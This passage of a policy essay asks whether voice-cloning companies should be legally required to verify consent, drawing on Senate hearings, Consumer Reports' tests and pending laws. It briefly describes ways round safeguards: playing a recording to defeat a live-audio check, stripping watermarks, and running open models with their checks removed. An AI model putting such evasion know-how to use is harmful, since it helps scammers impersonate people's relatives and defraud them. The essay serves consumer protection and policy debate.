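On 5 December 2023 Casey sent the FTC the letter he had promised at the hearing, joined by three other Democrats, Blumenthal, Gillibrand and John Fetterman (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2023). The senators noted that the FTC's consumer complaint database sorted more than 5.4 million reports from 2022 by features such as payment method. The database had added categories for cryptocurrency and payment apps, they wrote, but had none for AI. They asked how the agency would identify AI scams, how many involved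 voice cloning, and how it could tell that a scammer had used AI when the victim didn't know.

They wanted answers by 9 January 2024. The FTC had replied to an earlier letter from Casey by listing the kinds of scam that use AI, including family-emergency calls, but it does not appear to have published a reply to this one. The FBI later began publishing a count of complaints that mention AI. Federal counts would miss most scams even with better labels. Pape (2026), in *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses*, writes that victims report only 13 per cent of scams to federal agencies and the rest to banks and payment apps.

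The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in April 2025 that at least 13 federal agencies work on scams, largely independently, and that none knew of a government-wide strategy.

The Joint Economic Committee's Democrats reached a similar conclusion in a report on 27 October 2026, finding that the government has no single record of how much money it has seized from overseas scam operations or returned to victims, according to ABC News. The FBI told the Democrats it had returned $336 million in 2025, about 2 per cent of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses Americans reported to it that year. Justice Department officials said companies should do more to prevent scams, though Congress and regulators have given them little incentive to.

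Senator Maggie Hassan, who led the investigation, criticized banks less than online platforms. She told Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) that the financial industry had longer experience with scams, while social media companies were taking some steps but not enough. The Joint Economic Committee – Minority (2026) called for a mandatory national strategy and a single place to report scams and get help. Hassan and the Republican Rick Scott had introduced a bill in June to create that service, ReportScams.gov, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. People like Schildhorn could use it to report a scam that failed, though the police would still have to find the caller.

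## Should voice-cloning companies have to check consent?

Benda asked Congress for new duties on phone companies and online platforms, but not on voice-cloning companies. Other witnesses did want duties on voice-cloning companies, though in 2023 they mostly proposed ways to label or detect artificial speech. The explicit request for a consent check, in which the company confirms that the person whose voice it copies has agreed, came in November 2024.

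### From watermarks to consent

Watermarking puts a signal into AI-generated audio that people can't hear but software can detect. At the hearing where DeStefano testified, measures of this kind had the support of Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Romanoff also supported them at the hearing where Schildhorn testified. DeStefano warned in her written statement against leaving AI unregulated, but she asked for nothing specific from voice-cloning companies.

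A watermark does little to protect a parent who answers a scam call. Hany Farid, the Berkeley computer scientist who had doubted in 2023 that software could fake a terrified child, explained why to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 19 November 2024. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), he said that phone lines degrade sound so much that detecting a clone is very difficult, and that checking calls automatically would mean monitoring everybody's conversations. He said that even in better conditions, detection software is 90 to 95 per cent accurate "on a good day".

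A skilled criminal can also remove a watermark. Farid therefore wanted companies to combine text attached to the file, a watermark in the sound, and a digital signature that the company stores. The company could then still recognise its own output if someone removed the first two. That might help police who have a recording of the call, but only after the victim has lost the money.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, told the same hearing that many voice-cloning companies had few protections or none. One example of a protection, he said, was having the speaker read a script to show consent. When Senator Dan Sullivan asked who should face consequences for AI abuses, Brookman said that voice-cloning companies should require such a script "at the very least". Farid agreed that the burden should shift to the companies. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a company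 that lets anyone clone a voice by ticking a box to claim permission is "on the hook for this". He had little faith in phone companies, on which Benda would later put much of the burden, because they had not stopped ordinary spam calls.

Brookman's written statement bases its legal reasoning on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans business practices that cause consumers substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it (Brookman (2024), *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*). The FTC had used this test against Qchex, a company that let customers create cheques on any bank account without checking that they controlled the account. Brookman argued that voice-cloning companies are in a similar position, and that the more likely a product is to do harm, the more its maker should do to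 prevent it. Under his approach, a company would break the law only if it failed to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, so it would not have to pay for every scam.

In his written statement, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Farid (2024) wanted AI companies to know their customers, as banks must, so that users would not feel anonymous and investigators would have somewhere to start. He thought existing law should be enough to deal with fraud, and that the main obstacles were a shortage of police resources and inaction by social media companies.

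Consumer Reports again argued for consent scripts and customer identification in May 2025, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In July 2026, Winters went further and asked the Senate Special Committee on Aging for a law requiring "authentication and consent safeguards" before a company lets users clone a real person's voice. He wanted the same rule for realistic images.

The experts at that hearing didn't all agree on the remedy. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring and a former Department of Homeland Security official, recommended public education, better coordination between agencies, and wider use of detection and labelling technology. In his written testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, he neither recommended nor opposed a consent check, and he said he was leaving specific responses to Congress.

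### What Consumer Reports found

By the May 2025 hearing, Consumer Reports had finished the tests that Brookman mentioned. It picked six popular free or cheap products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio without proving that the speaker had agreed. According to its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), four of the companies failed to take basic steps to prevent this.

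The four were ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. eWeek reported that they relied on self-attestation, in which users simply confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. Descript made the speaker record a set consent statement. Resemble AI asked for audio recorded live, but the researchers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. This is why *Consumer Reports*, Gülen's (2025) article for the technology site Dataconomy, counts five companies with safeguards that users could bypass, rather than four. Most of the six also did little to identify their customers, and some asked only for a name or an email address.

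Six products are a small sample, and the researchers tested what a scammer could do rather than what scammers had done. But the results show that in early 2025 a stranger could clone someone's voice on several well-known services by making a false promise. Proof, an investigative news outlet, had reached much the same conclusion about eight services in 2024.

Senator Hassan cited both investigations in letters to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED on 16 April 2026. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked whether the company requires live audio or a unique script, and how it makes sure that such a recording is authentic. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had caught, and how many of those it caught only after the clone had been made. Her other questions covered scam phrases, banned users, reports to the police,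 and whether investigators can trace a recording back to the company.

On 27 July, two days before Winters testified, his organisation complained to the FTC and state attorneys general that Speechify still had "virtually no meaningful safeguards" against fraud (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint. The organisation campaigns for regulation, and no court or agency has endorsed its accusation, but the complaint suggests that bad publicity in 2025 did not resolve concerns about Speechify's safeguards.

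### The argument and the objections

The case for legally requiring voice-cloning companies to check consent is that anyone can clone a voice cheaply from a short recording, and police can rarely find the caller but can easily find the company. A consent check is also practical, since some companies already make the speaker take part.

The claim that voices are easy to clone is sound. Farid told the senators he needed about 20 seconds of audio, and his written statement cites an experiment in which listeners took a clone for the real person 80 per cent of the time. It is much less clear how often scammers use clones on families. Consumer Reports collected stories from members who had heard a relative's voice, but their stories have the same weakness as the Senate testimony. One woman's caller, posing as her grandson, said he had broken his nose in an accident, as did the caller who fooled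 Schildhorn.

Descript's consent statement shows that a check is possible, but it may be harder for other companies. Descript sells editing software, and many of its customers want to correct recordings of themselves. A company whose customers copy other people's voices would have to contact those people, and might lose business to a rival that skipped the check. This is a reason to make the check compulsory, so that companies don't lose customers to rivals that skip it.

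Police sometimes catch the scammers. Hassan's letter mentions a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for his role in a scam that took around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. But Schildhorn's experience with the police and the FBI is probably more typical. Voice-cloning companies are easy to find, but so are phone companies and banks, so that alone is not enough to make them responsible. Brookman gives a better reason, which is that the company can prevent some of the harm at low cost, while the person whose voice it copies may never know the clone exists.

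Criminals might respond to consent checks by switching to software without them. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells technology for authenticating digital content, told the 2024 hearing that some downloadable models are "ungovernable". Once someone has published the software, anyone can run a copy with the checks removed. Researchers at NCC Group, a security company, found in September 2025 that even people with limited skill and money could clone voices in real time. Brookman anticipated this objection, saying that scammers overwhelmingly use commercial tools. But he gave no figures, and scammers might stop using those tools if they became harder to use.

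A consent check would be most effective against amateurs. Brookman described a Maryland school's athletic director who, according to police, used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Someone like that might give up if the software required the principal to take part. A criminal organisation that calls thousands of families has more reason to set up its own software, and needs only one person who knows how.

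Weisman said in 2023 that scammers may ignore regulators. This is a weaker objection to requiring consent checks, because voice-cloning companies, not scammers, would have to obey the rule. But foreign companies that sell to Americans and have no office or assets in the United States may ignore regulators too. Regulators could press payment firms and app stores to drop these companies, but that takes time, and a new site can replace an old one.

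A scammer might also fake the consent. Resemble AI's experience shows that live recording is not enough if the software can't tell a person from a loudspeaker. Asking each speaker to read a new sentence works better, because a scammer won't find that sentence in an old Instagram video. The scammer could still make a clone on another service and have it read the sentence, but then they would already have the clone they wanted, so this is the problem of alternative software again. Scammers can therefore get around one company's check by using a competitor with a weaker one, which is another reason for a rule that covers all of them.

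A consent check would take most honest customers about a minute of reading aloud. But a badly written rule could shut out the people who need the technology most, because someone who can no longer speak clearly can't read out a consent script. Farid praised the technology's use by Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, who addressed the House in an AI version of her former voice. A law would need to give such people another way to consent, perhaps proof of identity with a signed statement, and let families consent for relatives who have died.

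Senator Braun worried in 2023 about smothering the technology. That concern is fair for a ban, or for making companies liable for every misuse, but a consent check is much narrower. Farid dismissed such warnings from the industry as "self-serving". Brookman went too far the other way when he told Sullivan that voice cloning was overwhelmingly likely to be used for harm. He offered no count of good and bad uses, and Consumer Reports itself says that voice cloning helps with audio editing and narration. The case for a consent check doesn't depend on his estimate, only on whether the harm the check prevents outweighs the burden it imposes.

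On that basis a consent check is worth requiring, mainly because it is cheap. But it would do nothing about the ready-made voices that many companies offer, which a scammer can use to play a bank employee or an online lover. ElevenLabs alone has thousands, including "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", a phrase quoted in Hassan's letter. Farid's proposal to identify customers would also address those scams, but it would cost more and take away the anonymity of users who have done nothing wrong. Criminals could get around it with stolen identities, but even a false account leaves payment details and a record of what the customer typed. All three victims' cases lacked that kind of evidence.

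### Would it have stopped the calls?

Joseph Cox would have passed any consent check, because he cloned his own voice. A thief trying to get into his account the same way would have had more trouble, at least on a service that required the person whose voice was being cloned to take part in the check.

Schildhorn's call came in February 2020, before today's cheap consumer services were available. Ferraro told the Aging Committee that it was the earliest case of its kind he knew of, but said only that Schildhorn believed the voice was a clone. If it was, the scammers probably used research software or something built for the purpose, which a duty on companies selling to the public would not have covered. If an actor imitated Schildhorn's son Brett instead, no voice-cloning company was involved and there was no consent check to make.

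DeStefano's call is harder to judge because nobody knows what tool the caller used, if any. Farid's 2024 statement evidently includes her story in a passage on AI-powered fraud, but he gives no new evidence that the voice was a clone. If the caller had used a commercial service with a proper consent check, he would have needed Brie to take part. She was 15, and ElevenLabs now prohibits cloning a minor's voice, although Hassan asked in her letter how the company enforces this. If he had used downloadable software, he would have faced no check.

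The same uncertainty applies to Del Mastro's case, but by May 2026 the caller had far more tools to choose from. This makes it more likely both that he could have used a commercial service and that he could have managed without one. A consent check might have stopped Del Mastro's call or DeStefano's, but it would not have stopped Cox and almost certainly would not have stopped Schildhorn's caller.

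### What the law requires

No federal law appears to require a consent check as of December 2026. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically bans faking someone's voice without their consent. Ferraro told the Aging Committee in July 2026 that there was still no national law on deepfakes. He was speaking broadly, since the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers fake intimate images, though not voice scams.

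The bills before Congress have mostly concerned misuse. Early in 2026, Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would create a federal framework against digital impersonation fraud, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The NO FAKES Act, which Senator Blackburn promoted at the 2024 hearing, would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. It would also cover products designed mainly to make such copies, but people could sue only after the event, and the bill would not require companies to verify consent in advance.

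Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. It protects a person's voice and allows claims against the maker of a tool whose main purpose is to copy a particular person without authorisation. A service that can copy anybody may not be covered. California's AI Transparency Act, whose main duties were due to begin in August 2026, requires large AI companies to offer detection tools and put hidden markers in their output. This adopts the watermarking idea of 2023, but a company can comply without asking whose voice it is copying.

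The FTC could have moved faster than Congress. It has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies since April 2024, and in February 2024 it proposed extending the rule to individuals. According to Consumer Reports, the proposal would make a company liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use its product to impersonate people. A company that skipped consent checks would then find it harder to plead ignorance, though the proposal would not require them. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* (2025) asked the agency to resume work on the proposal and investigate voice-cloning companies. The extension was still only a proposal when Ferraro testified in July 2026.

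The FTC has since become less willing to blame toolmakers. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose software could write unlimited fake reviews, and Brookman cited the case as a model for voice cloning. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Winters called a "corporate pardon". Now that it has set aside the Rytr order, the agency is unlikely to pursue ElevenLabs or Speechify on the same theory, because voice cloning has more honest uses than a fake-review generator. State attorneys general can still bring cases under their own consumer-protection laws, and the Consumer Federation of America also sent them its complaint about Speechify.
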